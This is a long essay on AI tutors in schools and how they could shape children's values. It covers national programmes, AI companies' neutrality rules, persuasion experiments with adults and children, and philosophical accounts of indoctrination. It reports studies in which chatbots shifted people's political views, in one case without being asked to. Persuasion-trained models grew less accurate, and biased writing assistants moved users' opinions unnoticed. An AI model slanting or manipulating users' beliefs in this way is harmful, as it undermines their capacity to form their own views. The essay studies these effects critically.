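China has almost 200 million primary and secondary pupils, and nearly half of its provinces and municipalities have binding plans for AI in education, according to Reuters' *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*. Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of lessons about AI a year in each grade. Ningxia and Gansu plan to put AI literacy into school entrance exams by 2027, and Yunnan intends to have AI record and analyse lessons in 14,000 classrooms. Most of these plans concern lessons about AI or classroom monitoring rather than teaching by AI.

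Funan County Qinqing High School, in rural Anhui, has too few qualified teachers, so its 4,000 pupils learn their core subjects from AI-generated lessons on tablets. The headmaster, Yang Tianliang, told Reuters that the school uses models from Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and estimated that at least 200 other schools were trying something similar. So a Chinese school can pick its own model, but these companies must all follow the same state rules on what their models may output, and switching models would change the style of a lesson about Taiwan far more than its conclusion.

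Estonia has a single programme, AI Leap, run by a foundation. Estonian researchers and OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, are building a learning app that asks questions and gives hints instead of answers. A working group at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics examined the app and listed 12 risks related to teaching, society, and infrastructure and governance. Sutrop's *AI Leap requires technological courage and educational wisdom* presents the analysis and singles out what she calls "value drift". Training data, safety filters, company policies and commercial aims all shape a model's answers, and their effect can build up unintentionally through the examples the model keeps choosing and the way it frames a problem. Hanna's thirty stories out of forty would be an example.

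Sutrop wants Estonians to make the important choices about values openly and democratically, rather than leave them to a foreign company's default settings. She doesn't want a single moral doctrine built into the app. She also warns that teachers can't yet see enough of what pupils do in the app, so it could become a second teacher working unseen beside the first. For now, OpenAI's defaults probably determine most of what the app would say on questions its Estonian designers did not consider.

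Israel's education ministry keeps more of the decision for itself. Its Project 720 began with 28 schools in 2025–26 and has expanded to more than 180, with about 300 more applying, and the ministry wants it in every school within three years, according to JNS's *Israel’s AI classroom experiment is going national*. The ministry approves every tool, including Google's Gemini and a bot the ministry built itself, and teachers can watch what pupils do in real time. Parents must consent from Grade 4. The ministry lists biased content among the risks of its bot, but only in the same entry as factual errors. Approving tools gives the ministry fairly limited control, since officials approve Gemini without seeing most of the conversations it will have.

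### American parents object, mostly on other grounds

American school districts choose their own software, and the two largest have recently restricted AI. In September 2026 New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools that pupils use directly in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles followed with restrictions for all ages. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*, traces both decisions to campaigns by parents. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the government plans trials of AI tutoring in England that could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils within two years, and that professional tutors fear nobody will supervise the tools properly.

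The American parents mainly worry about learning, well-being and privacy, not about what the AI teaches children to believe. The safeguards on offer have the same focus. The American Federation of Teachers, a large union, wrote ten standards that Microsoft and then Anthropic accepted. They forbid companies to train AI models on pupils' data, ban chatbots designed to make children emotionally attached to them, and let schools end contracts and seek damages. Keierleber quotes a campaigning mother who dismissed the standards as "a giant nothingburger".

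The rule on training data may do more than its supporters intended. It stops a company from training its next model on what today's pupils tell the current one, which is one way a tutor could come to learn from people it had taught, but the company could still consult those pupils once they grow up. By contrast, xAI expects its partnership with El Salvador to produce new datasets, though it hasn't specified what they will contain.

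Choosing a vendor may also give a district less control than it seems to. According to Keierleber, Google told school districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features, and 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate.

### Rules for questions that divide people

When a school or ministry leaves a question open, the AI company's rules for its model usually determine how the tutor answers. Two leading AI companies publish their rules.

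OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells models not to steer users towards any agenda of their own, including through selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. A model should describe the significant views on a disputed topic fairly and weight them in proportion to the evidence. On most moral questions it should set out the considerations without taking a side, but it should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

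Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should earn the trust of people across the political spectrum, use neutral words instead of loaded ones, give balanced information and generally keep its opinions on heated issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people dislike it. One reason given, which applies directly to teaching, is that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

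The two documents agree on most points and differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI concentrates on forbidding steering, while Anthropic concentrates on the restraint it expects from a model with so large an audience. Businesses that build products on either company's models can change some of the default behaviour, so a school's version may behave differently from the public one.

Both companies have also tested their models for political bias. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of it. A month later Anthropic gave six models pairs of requests that took opposite political sides and checked whether each handled both equally well. Its own models scored about 95%, roughly level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Grok 4, while Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Both companies ran their own tests and used AI to grade the results. The tests looked for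 bias in single exchanges on well-known political topics, so they would miss a reading list that leans towards residences for the old, because no story on the list is biased and few people would call the subject political.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. A 2024 technical standard describes how to test compliance. A company prepares one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first bank and no more than 5% of the second.

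The published rules for American models are meant to stop them favouring one group of citizens over another, whereas the Chinese rules openly require models to favour the state's position. This openness helps outsiders study the effect, but it may not help pupils much, judging by the study of China's politics textbooks.

### How far can a chatbot move an adult?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 adults took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for the policy, and then rated it again. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to an AI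 or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The AI moved people's ratings by roughly 13 or 14 points more than the control conversation did. Every group of humans moved them less, including professional canvassers and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international championships.

| Human persuaders | Points moved, against control | AI's lead in points |
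|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity.

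The AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false.

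That last finding, though it comes from adults, is the most worrying for schools, because a pupil who can't tell which claims are false has to rely on whoever built the tutor. But a tutor that gives pupils facts faster than they can keep up would be a bad tutor, and one that asks questions, as Estonia's is meant to, gives up much of the advantage of presenting many facts.

Earlier experiments had similar results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 British adults. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for a candidate before real elections.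 Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition voters in Canada and Poland moved about 10.

All of these experiments used AIs that had been told to persuade. A tutor with an unintended slant is more like the chatbots in *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter and colleagues, 2024), which nobody had asked to favour a candidate. In that study, 935 American voters discussed the 2024 election with three chatbots, and the Democratic candidate's lead among them widened from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points after five exchanges. This is a single study of one unusual election, and it measured stated preferences rather than votes.

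### Writing alongside a slanted assistant

Schoolchildren use AI to write as well as to answer questions, and its influence on them is harder to notice when they write because its suggestions don't look like arguments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested the next few words, which the researchers had set up to favor one side or the other. The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

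The suggestions may have shifted attitudes simply by reminding people of arguments on one side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, tested this explanation in two further experiments with about 2,600 people. People's attitudes shifted less when they read the same suggestions as an ordinary list than when they wrote with them. Most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

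This resembles the older finding that people like an option more once they have chosen it. Someone who accepts a suggested sentence has, in a small way, made the argument herself, and a pupil might do so several times in every essay. However, the experiments tested a single piece of writing on a single topic and measured opinion straight afterwards, when any such effect would be largest.

### Children and machines

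There is much less evidence on children, and most of it concerns robots. *Children Conform, Adults Resist* (Vollmer and colleagues, 2018) adapted a test by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a person says which of several lines matches another in length after hearing others give an obviously wrong answer. In this version, the others were three small humanoid robots. Children aged seven to nine got 87% of the answers right when alone and 75% with the robots present, and 74% of their wrong answers matched the robots'. Adults went along with a group of people but not with the robots.

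This is good evidence that a machine can have a social influence on young children that it doesn't have on adults, but it doesn't show that the children believed the robots. Some may have seen the right answer and not wanted to stand out, and a child who agrees aloud that a short line is long probably won't still think so the next day.

Williams and colleagues (2018) looked more directly at values in *"My Doll Says It's OK"*, a small study at the MIT Media Lab. They had children talk to a doll that offered opinions about right and wrong. Some children changed their moral judgements to match the doll's, but the doll did not get them to disobey instructions. It's hard to know what to make of a result from so few children and one short session.

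In the experiments with adults, the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew little about the policy (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4). Children know little about most policies, so the AI's lead might be large with them too, but extending the pattern to a seven-year-old is a guess, because even an ill-informed adult has settled values to judge a policy by.

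### Test scores are a different measurement

Probably no one has yet studied what pupils value after months with an AI tutor. The published evaluations of the programmes above measured other things.

El Salvador's pilot tested 1,198 pupils in reading, maths and science, and their results were comparable with the averages for Germany and Sweden. This is weak evidence even about learning. According to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026), the government chose schools with good connections, prepared teachers and a willingness to take part, and the programme also brought training, materials and closer monitoring. Bukele has stressed that the AI can't take all the credit. The next stage depends on similar measurements, because the World Bank (2026) approved a US$501 million loan for the country's schools that pays out as the ministry shows progress in learning, use of technology and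 the running of the system.

Israel's outside evaluators came a little closer to measuring a change in values. They followed 716 pupils in 21 schools and measured "agency", roughly a pupil's sense of directing her own learning. Agency rose among the weakest pupils while it fell in a comparison group, but the average for all pupils barely changed. Where schools used the platform without structured mentoring, struggling pupils suffered first. Agency is a disposition that could affect how well someone resists being told what to think, but the evaluators didn't ask what pupils believed.

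In China, a study of nearly 27,000 teenagers linked AI use to an 18% rise in homework scores and a 20% fall in monthly exam scores within six months, according to Reuters. A survey of more than 320,000 pupils found that those who used AI at least three times a week had weaker analytical and creative skills. Neither study shows that AI caused the difference, since struggling pupils may use it more. J-PAL's *AI for social good* reports consistent gains from older software that adjusts exercises to each pupil, especially for weaker pupils and when the software supplements a teacher. Brookings' *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes* (2026), which summarises a year-long study, concludes that on present trends AI's risks to pupils outweigh its benefits, but that there is still time to change course.

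None of these findings, good or bad, would settle anything about values. Two AI tutors could teach reading equally well using different stories. One might use Hanna's forty stories, thirty of them about residences for the old, and the other a set of forty with only ten on that subject. Their pupils would get the same scores on any reading test, but the stories might lead them to vote differently at eighteen.

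Learning affects values indirectly, and a good tutor deserves credit for that. A child who reads well can learn from books and newspapers that her tutor didn't choose. In a school with no qualified teacher, the alternative to an AI tutor may be very little teaching.

### From fourteen minutes to twelve years

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation seems to fade. Five to ten months after Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments, 2,782 of the participants rated the policies again. The AI's effect in that group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on responses to a new request for donations.

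In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about a fifth and had not recovered two months later. Perhaps a change lasts longer when people give up a belief for reasons that answer their particular doubts. An AI tutor that taught a pupil for years would have many chances to offer such reasons, good or bad.

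Nobody has shown what happens when the conversations continue. Suppose Hanna discusses the care of the old with her AI once a year from the age of six to seventeen, and that 1.9 points of each conversation's effect remain a year later. If these remaining effects add up and never fade, her views at eighteen will be 12 × 1.9, or about 23 points, from where they would otherwise have been. If each one only replaces the last, the difference will be 1.9 points. The experiments are compatible with both outcomes, and Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on whether the effects of repeated conversations compound. Real conversations would also number in the thousands, on every subject, and would not be attempts to persuade.

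The fading does not prove that schools are safe from slant. Human persuaders also had almost no lasting effect by the same measure, yet human-written textbooks changed what Chinese students thought for at least a few years afterwards. A short conversation with a stranger is a poor model of a lesson, because pupils come back the next day, sit exams on the material, hear it from their friends and often build on it in later lessons.

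The experiments could also overstate the AI's influence. Their participants were paid volunteers who gave the AI their full attention for a quarter of an hour, which a bored class of twelve-year-olds won't do. Hanna also has parents, a grandfather and friends, people she knows and trusts, who may contradict what the AI teaches. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their AI beat strangers but might not beat someone the listener already knows.

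The experiments establish only that a chatbot can change an adult's stated opinion in minutes, sometimes without being asked to, and that people are poor at noticing when it misinforms them or favors one side. They don't measure its effect on children, but they give good reason to do so.

AI tutors are reaching schools at different times, as China's new textbooks did, so researchers could compare pupils who have them with pupils who don't yet. In Israel, more than 180 schools have Project 720 and about 300 others have asked to join. The comparison would be fair because both groups volunteered. Researchers could survey pupils in both groups now, and again each year until they are adults, on questions like the care of the old. They would have to start soon, because the ministry plans to bring the programme to every Israeli school within three years.

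## When does teaching values to a child become indoctrination?

Surveys of Israeli pupils could show that an AI tutor had changed what they value, but not whether it had done anything wrong. A teacher who gets a bully to feel sorry for his victims has changed the bully's values too, and hardly anyone would object. People usually call the wrongful kind of change indoctrination, but they seldom agree about when the word applies. *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, American Philosophical Association, 2026) describes a typical school dispute, in which one side calls a book or topic indoctrination, the other denies it, and the argument stalls until whoever has the power to decide, from a school to the Supreme Court, issues a verdict.

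Philosophers of education have been trying to define indoctrination since the 1960s. Some define it by the teacher's method, others by what she teaches, what she intends, or the state of her pupils' minds afterwards. *DDI, ESK, and ME* (2009) criticizes four decades of this work as repetitive and inconclusive. The definitions conflict in ways that help to show what each one protects.

### Method, content, intention and result

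On the method test, a teacher indoctrinates if she uses techniques that bypass her pupils' reason, such as drill, threats or a ban on questions. The standard counterexample is the times tables, which children learn by chanting without anyone objecting. In 1973 the philosopher David Cooper tried to fix the test by condemning drill only where a rational method was available. But a teacher could explain every multiplication, and she uses drill because explaining would take far too long, so Cooper's version still condemns her. Under the method test, a cult leader who welcomes questions and wins his followers by charm also wouldn't count as indoctrinating them.

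Ivan Snook, another philosopher of education, imagined a head teacher who hears that a class is chanting. He goes back to his work if the children are chanting the spelling of "enough", but begins to worry if they are chanting that the prime minister is a scoundrel. This suggests that indoctrination depends on what is taught, which Antony Flew put as "no doctrines, no indoctrination". Doctrines, in this sense, are unproven beliefs that belong to a whole outlook and affect how people live. The usual examples are religious and political.

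Beddor (2023) gives a counterexample in philosophy lecture slides, in which guards at a "Darwinist re-education center" make the inmates recite *The Origin of Species* at dawn and punish anyone who raises a doubt with latrine duty. After two years the inmates believe fervently in evolution. This looks like a clear case of indoctrination, even though evolution is true and is neither a religion nor a political programme.

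Snook thought a teacher indoctrinates if she intends her pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. John White proposed a similar definition in 1967, and in 2016 he changed the intention to preventing reflection on a belief. Defining indoctrination by intention explains why it is a serious accusation, since the indoctrinator is then to blame. But a teacher who grew up in a closed community may sincerely want her pupils to think, and still pass on the habit of never questioning what the community believes. Casement (1983) argues in *Another Look At Indoctrination* that all attempts to make intention a necessary condition fail, and that the debate had neglected the learner's experience.

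For an AI tutor, the weakness matters more, because its choice of stories could influence Hanna without anyone intending it.

The fourth test is how the pupil ends up holding her beliefs. Eamonn Callan and Dylan Arena argued in 2009 that indoctrination is teaching that produces closed-minded belief. On their definition, a belief is closed-minded if "excessive emotional attachment" to its being true makes the believer unable or unwilling to give due weight to reasons against it. In a passage that Pomona College quotes, they say this teaching wrongs the pupil because the teacher has used her greater power to take away the pupil's freedom to make up her own mind.

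Siegel (2009), in *Open-mindedness, Critical Thinking, and Indoctrination*, agrees that the result makes teaching indoctrination. But he thinks an indoctrinated person's underlying fault is holding beliefs without basing them on evidence, whatever the cause, and that closed-mindedness is only one sign of it. Callan and Arena reply that gullible or lazy believers have a different fault, so a teacher who produces them isn't indoctrinating.

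This dispute matters in practice for AI tutors. Suppose Hanna believes whatever her tutor tells her because it has always been right about fractions. She has no emotional stake in these beliefs and would drop one as soon as the tutor did. Callan and Arena's definition would not count her as indoctrinated, but Siegel's would, at least partly, since both sides treat indoctrination as a matter of degree that a person can later overcome. I think Siegel's definition is better for AI tutors, because they could easily lead a pupil like this to believe anything.

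The outcome test also has awkward cases. A pupil might leave an ordinary geography lesson convinced that the Earth is round and refuse to consider any argument against it, but few people would blame the teacher. Ranalli's *Indoctrination* (2022) discusses a dogmatic believer of this kind. *Closed-minded belief and Indoctrination* deals with such cases by requiring that the closed-mindedness be caused by a warning in the lesson itself that it's wicked or foolish to take the alternatives seriously, such as "Decent people don't ask that." Geography lessons rarely include such a warning, so they would rarely count as indoctrination.

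### Teaching as true only what good reasons settle

Whichever definition of indoctrination a teacher accepts, she needs to know which moral claims she may teach as true, since people disagree about much of morality. Michael Hand argues in *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018) that she may teach a claim as true when the reasons for it are sound, and must otherwise leave pupils to form their own views.

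In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand sorts moral standards into three groups. Justified standards, such as keeping promises and not cheating, have decisive reasons in their favor, and the teacher should try to get pupils to understand and accept those reasons. Unjustified standards, which in his view include the prohibition of homosexual acts, have decisive reasons against them, and the teacher should try to get pupils to see what is wrong with the arguments for them. For controversial standards the arguments are inconclusive, so the teacher should explain both sides and stop there. His two examples are a duty to vote and "do not eat meat".

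Hand's scheme depends on his definition of indoctrination, which is causing people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. He reasons that if the evidence for a belief is inconclusive, a teacher can't reliably get a class to accept it by evidence alone and will have to add pressure or charm. Beliefs that pupils acquire this way are hard to correct later, because evidence had little to do with why they hold them.

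Hand (2018) also has to show that some standards are justified. In *Moral education and indoctrination*, he starts from three facts that he takes to be permanent. People are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, they care less about strangers than about themselves and their families, and there is never enough of everything to go round. Conflict therefore keeps recurring, and everyone has reason to want shared rules against killing, stealing and lying, with penalties for breaking them.

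White objects that a pupil could accept all this and still steal sweets, since society won't collapse over a bag of sweets. Hand answers that the argument is meant to give her a reason to become someone who doesn't steal, and that her habits and conscience will then keep her from stealing sweets. She could pretend to be that kind of person, but she would have to keep pretending even with her family and closest friends, and she presumably cares at least a little about the people she would steal from.

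Other critics accept more of the theory but doubt that teachers can apply it. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020) agrees that a teacher can pass on her moral beliefs without indoctrinating anyone, but warns that she may mistake a controversial standard for a settled one. In 1950, many British teachers would have classed the prohibition of homosexual acts as justified. *Moving beyond rationalistic responses to the concern about indoctrination in moral education* goes further, arguing that the argument from conflict fails on its own terms and could lead a teacher who relies on it to indoctrinate without noticing. Clayton and Stevens think whether people reasonably disagree is irrelevant.

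I find Ferkany's objection the most relevant to a teacher of small children. He points out that this definition seems to cover beliefs but not desires. Hanna's stories might give her no new belief about the care of the old, only a warm feeling towards residences. Hand does say that cultivating children's feelings and habits is defensible only alongside inquiry into the reasons for them. But a child acquires many of those feelings at six, years before she can follow the inquiry.

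### The adult she will become

In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". Adults have a right to choose their own religion, work and way of life. A nine-year-old can't yet exercise that right, but somebody could violate it in advance by raising her so that only one life is possible when she grows up. Her parents and teachers therefore hold the right in trust for her.

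His test case was *Wisconsin v. Yoder*. Wisconsin required children to attend school until sixteen. Jonas Yoder and Wallace Miller, both Old Order Amish, and Adin Yutzy, a Conservative Amish Mennonite, took their children out after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen. They believed high school would draw the children away from their faith, and the Amish trained them at home for farm and household work. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled for the parents. Teaching American History's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972) notes that the ruling exempted the young people of an entire religion from a general law.

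Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had treated the case as a contest between the parents and the state. The title of Buss's *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* comes from his concern for what the children themselves wanted. Frieda had testified that she shared her parents' objection to high school, but the other two children had not testified. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) describes the case as showing what happens when a fifteen-year-old can't decide about her own education.

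Asking the children would not have removed Feinberg's worry. By fifteen, Frieda had spent her whole life among people who thought high school was dangerous, so her testimony raises the same doubt as Hanna's first consultation.

The usual objection to a child's right to an open future is that no upbringing keeps every future open. A girl who practices the violin has less time for gymnastics, and the philosopher Claudia Mills has argued that learning a few things in depth may serve a child better than trying a little of everything. Some philosophers of religious education add that a child raised in a faith understands better than an outsider what she would be accepting or rejecting. If the right only forbids closing too many futures, someone has to decide how many is too many. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child’s right to an open future*, which discusses the right in debates over genetic selection,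 reports considerable dispute about when an intervention threatens it.

Amy Gutmann, a political theorist, was more concerned with the child as a future citizen. In *Democratic Education* (1987), she argues that democratic majorities should decide what schools teach, within limits. One is nonrepression, which, in the wording Pamental (1998) quotes, stops "the state and any group within it" from using education to restrict rational deliberation about the good life and the good society. Another is nondiscrimination, which requires that every educable child receive an adequate education. *Republican Citizenship* (1988), a review of the book, explains that stifling children's critical faculties is repression because it would keep them from taking part in a deliberative democracy as adults.

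Gutmann (1993), in *Democracy & democratic education*, accepts that one generation forms the next. She calls her ideal "conscious social reproduction" and adds democratic deliberation to the two limits. She opposes giving anyone exclusive authority over education, whether parents, professionals or philosopher-kings, if they shield themselves from public accountability. Plato's city would fail on that point however wise its rulers were, and so would an AI that chose the lessons and was accountable to nobody.

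The main difficulty with Gutmann's rule is that teaching children to deliberate isn't neutral. Parents who want their children to obey scripture without weighing it against other views will see lessons in critical reasoning as an attack on their faith, and Gutmann has to tell them that the needs of democracy come first. Her rule is also permissive, since it lets a majority use the schools to turn pupils into patriots or environmentalists, as long as the pupils can still argue about it.

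### Three answers to a nine-year-old

Nine-year-old Hanna visits a farm with her class, meets some pigs, and asks her AI tutor that evening whether it is wrong to eat animals.

A reassuring answer might be, "No, it isn't wrong. People have always eaten animals, and farmers take good care of them. You don't need to worry about it."

A vegetarian answer might be: "Yes, I think it is. Pigs can feel pain and fear, and most people here can stay healthy without meat. If we can avoid hurting an animal, we should. Do you see any mistake in that?"

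An open answer might be: "People who have thought hard about this disagree. Some think that because pigs feel pain, we shouldn't kill them for food we could do without. Others think it's all right if the animals had good lives, or that people matter more than animals. What do you think, and what would change your mind?"

| Test | Reassuring answer | Vegetarian answer | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
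| Method | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Content | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Intention | Depends on the tutor's aim | Passes | Passes |
| Closed-mindedness | Probably passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Hand's rule | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Open future | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Nonrepression | Fails if it is a policy | Passes | Passes |

The entries for content are based on the assumption that any verdict on a disputed moral question counts as doctrine, and those for intention on the assumption that the tutor is sincere when it invites disagreement.

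The reassuring answer does worst, although it's probably close to what many parents say. It offers a tradition and a doubtful fact, then tells Hanna to stop thinking about it. If the answer was meant only to help her sleep well, it passes the intention test. Few people would call a tired father an indoctrinator for saying the same thing once at dinner. The outcome test explains why, since one remark seldom closes a mind, though several hundred might. A ministry that ordered the tutor to answer every child this way would be restricting deliberation, which nonrepression forbids.

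The vegetarian answer passes a method test because the AI gives reasons and asks for objections, but Hand would rule the answer out because the arguments about meat are inconclusive. I think he is right about Hanna. She is nine and the AI knows far more than she does, so she is in no position to find the mistake it asks her to look for. The same answer would be an ordinary argument if the AI gave it to a twenty-year-old philosophy student.

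The open answer on eating meat passes every test, provided the question really is open. Hand says that presenting a settled standard as if it were controversial is "tantamount to deception". A committed vegetarian thinks the open answer is like a balanced lesson on slavery in a slave-owning country. Hand's argument for justified standards doesn't settle whether eating meat is wrong, because it rests on people's need to avoid conflict with one another, and pigs can't make or break agreements. If a superintelligence found a decisive argument against eating meat, Hand's rule would require it to teach that argument as true. People would then have to decide whether to trust its judgement that the argument was decisive, much as Plato's farmers had to trust the philosophers.

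The open future test gives Hanna's tutor almost no guidance, because Hanna can start or stop eating meat at any age. The test was made for larger decisions, such as whether a child goes to school at all.

### Governing influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran call influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable" and want designers to limit and direct it. A philosopher of education could accept this and still want to forbid some kinds of teaching. Hand's *Does indoctrination still matter?* (2025) rejects the objection that indoctrination is unavoidable. Hanna's tutor will inevitably influence her view of pigs, but it doesn't have to tell her that she needn't think about them.

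They propose five limits. The AI should not bring a person's wants, goals and values into conflict beyond a set amount. The person should still endorse the course of events at the end. The AI may change her preferences only by a limited amount and at a limited speed, compared with what would have happened otherwise. It must not make her factual beliefs less accurate. If it's unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

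Three of these work fairly well on the meat question. The limit on factual error rules out telling Hanna that farmers take good care of their animals if many don't. It doesn't apply to the moral verdict, because Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from it. Keeping options open under uncertainty favours the open answer, since nobody knows what Hanna will care about at thirty.

The limit on the AI's influence needs a comparison, and the one suggested for education is a human tutor. The formula measures the gap between Hanna's views and those she would have had with that tutor, and counts it again in every period it lasts. A gap that opens at nine and lasts until she leaves school therefore uses up much more of the allowed influence than one of the same size that opens at seventeen, which seems right for a child. But the tutor could be a pig farmer's daughter or a vegetarian from the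 city, and the choice between them determines which of the AI's answers count as influence.

The other two limits help less. Hanna loves both sausages and pigs, so the open answer increases the conflict between her wants and her values, while the reassuring answer removes it. Unless the designers tolerate a good deal of inner conflict, the rule favours the reassuring answer, which fails most of the other tests. Asking whether she endorses the result at the end has the same problem that Carroll and colleagues found with final reward. The tutor might have made her a grateful vegetarian or a contented meat-eater, and she would approve in either case.

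Kanwal and Tran concede that their limits are only one possible set and leave the size of each allowance open. They also accept that comparing against no intervention is unsuitable when someone's preferences already reflect harm, such as addiction or discrimination. Their scheme is better understood as a list of things to measure than as a way to tell which changes are good.

### A shift too small to see in one child

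Suppose that half a million children turn nine each year, and that the AI gives all of them the open answer, always mentioning the pigs' pain first. Suppose also that this conversation and others like it raise the share who grow up thinking it wrong to eat animals from 20 in every 100 to 23. That adds 15,000 people with this view to each year's cohort, who will eventually vote or answer consultations about farming.

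No teacher here has indoctrinated anyone by any of the tests. Every child heard both sides and reasoned about them. If one of the 15,000 who would not otherwise have reached this view reviewed the conversation at eighteen, she would find nothing to complain about. She couldn't tell that she was one of them, because 20 of the 23 would have reached the same view anyway. Nonrepression comes closest to covering the case because it applies to whole states and groups, but it forbids restricting deliberation, and these children deliberated.

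A cap on the AI's influence over each pupil does no better. A regulator might reasonably allow a slant that moves each cohort's views only slightly beyond those of the adults it joins. But if nothing independent pulled opinion back, it would keep drifting for as long as the AI taught, even though every pupil stayed within the limit. Kanwal and Tran recognise that the problem becomes harder when people's preferences change together, and leave it to future work. Comparing the AI with a human tutor would not reveal the drift either, because after a few decades the AI would have taught the human tutors too.

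## Does it matter if one superintelligence replaces many parents and schools as teacher?

Someone always shapes a child's values. Hanna didn't choose her parents, her town or her school, and nobody asked whether she minded growing up to share their values. Her parents and teachers had little time, knew little about most subjects, and held prejudices they had never examined. If an AI teaches her more patiently, more truthfully and with less bias, it is hard to see what she loses when it replaces them.

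This objection may well be right for a single child, but it is weaker for a whole country. Suppose a country has 1,000 schools, and each one leans towards or away from residences for the old, typically by 0.5 standard deviations of adult opinion. If the schools lean independently, their slants mostly cancel, and the country's average slant is typically only 0.5/√1,000, or about 0.016. Now suppose one AI replaces all the schools and leans by 0.1. Most children then have a much less slanted teacher, but the country's average slant is about six times larger.

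The result depends on how much the schools differ. If all 1,000 also shared a slant of 0.2, as British schools once shared a view of homosexuality, the AI would halve the average. So the objection is strongest where human teaching is already uniform. Where teaching varies, a pupil can meet someone from another school and learn that what she took for common sense was a local habit.

### Mill's competing experiments

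John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He argued that it moulds them to suit whoever holds the most power, such as a monarch, a priesthood or "the majority of the existing generation". An AI that teaches what living adults endorse would be moulding students to suit that majority. Mill also thought such a system does more damage as it becomes more efficient, so an excellent teacher would have worried him more than a clumsy one.

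Mill still wanted every child to have an education. He considered it a moral crime to bring a child into the world without a fair prospect of training its mind, and he thought fathers who claimed absolute control over their children confused liberty with power over someone else. In his view, the state should make education compulsory, help poor families with the fees, and let parents choose the school. Public examiners would test children every year, starting with whether they could read, and fine fathers whose children could not. On religion and politics, examiners would ask only who holds an opinion and on what grounds. An atheist might have to explain the evidence for Christianity but would never have to profess it. Mill would accept state schools as one experiment among many, or as the lesser evil in a society that couldn't provide schools any other way.

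A single AI could avoid uniform lessons by giving every child a different tutor. It could also try a thousand ways of teaching history and keep the ones that work. But Mill wanted the experiments to compete, so people must be able to continue with a method after the authorities have judged it a failure. If one AI runs and judges all the experiments, they will differ only as long as it finds the differences useful. Mill suggested a better job for a central authority, which was to collect and share the results of other people's trials. A superintelligence could do that very well without teaching anyone.

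Mill also feared a government that employed all the ablest people, because nobody outside it would know enough to criticise it. A superintelligence would create this problem from the start. His remedy was for ordinary people to do some things themselves, such as serving on juries, even where officials might do them better, because people learn judgement by using it. If parents and teachers stopped deciding what children should learn, they would lose practice in the judgement they would need to check the AI.

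### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, was more concerned with whether teachers answer to anything than with how many there are. In *On the abolition of man* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith summarises the argument of Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943) and then criticises it.

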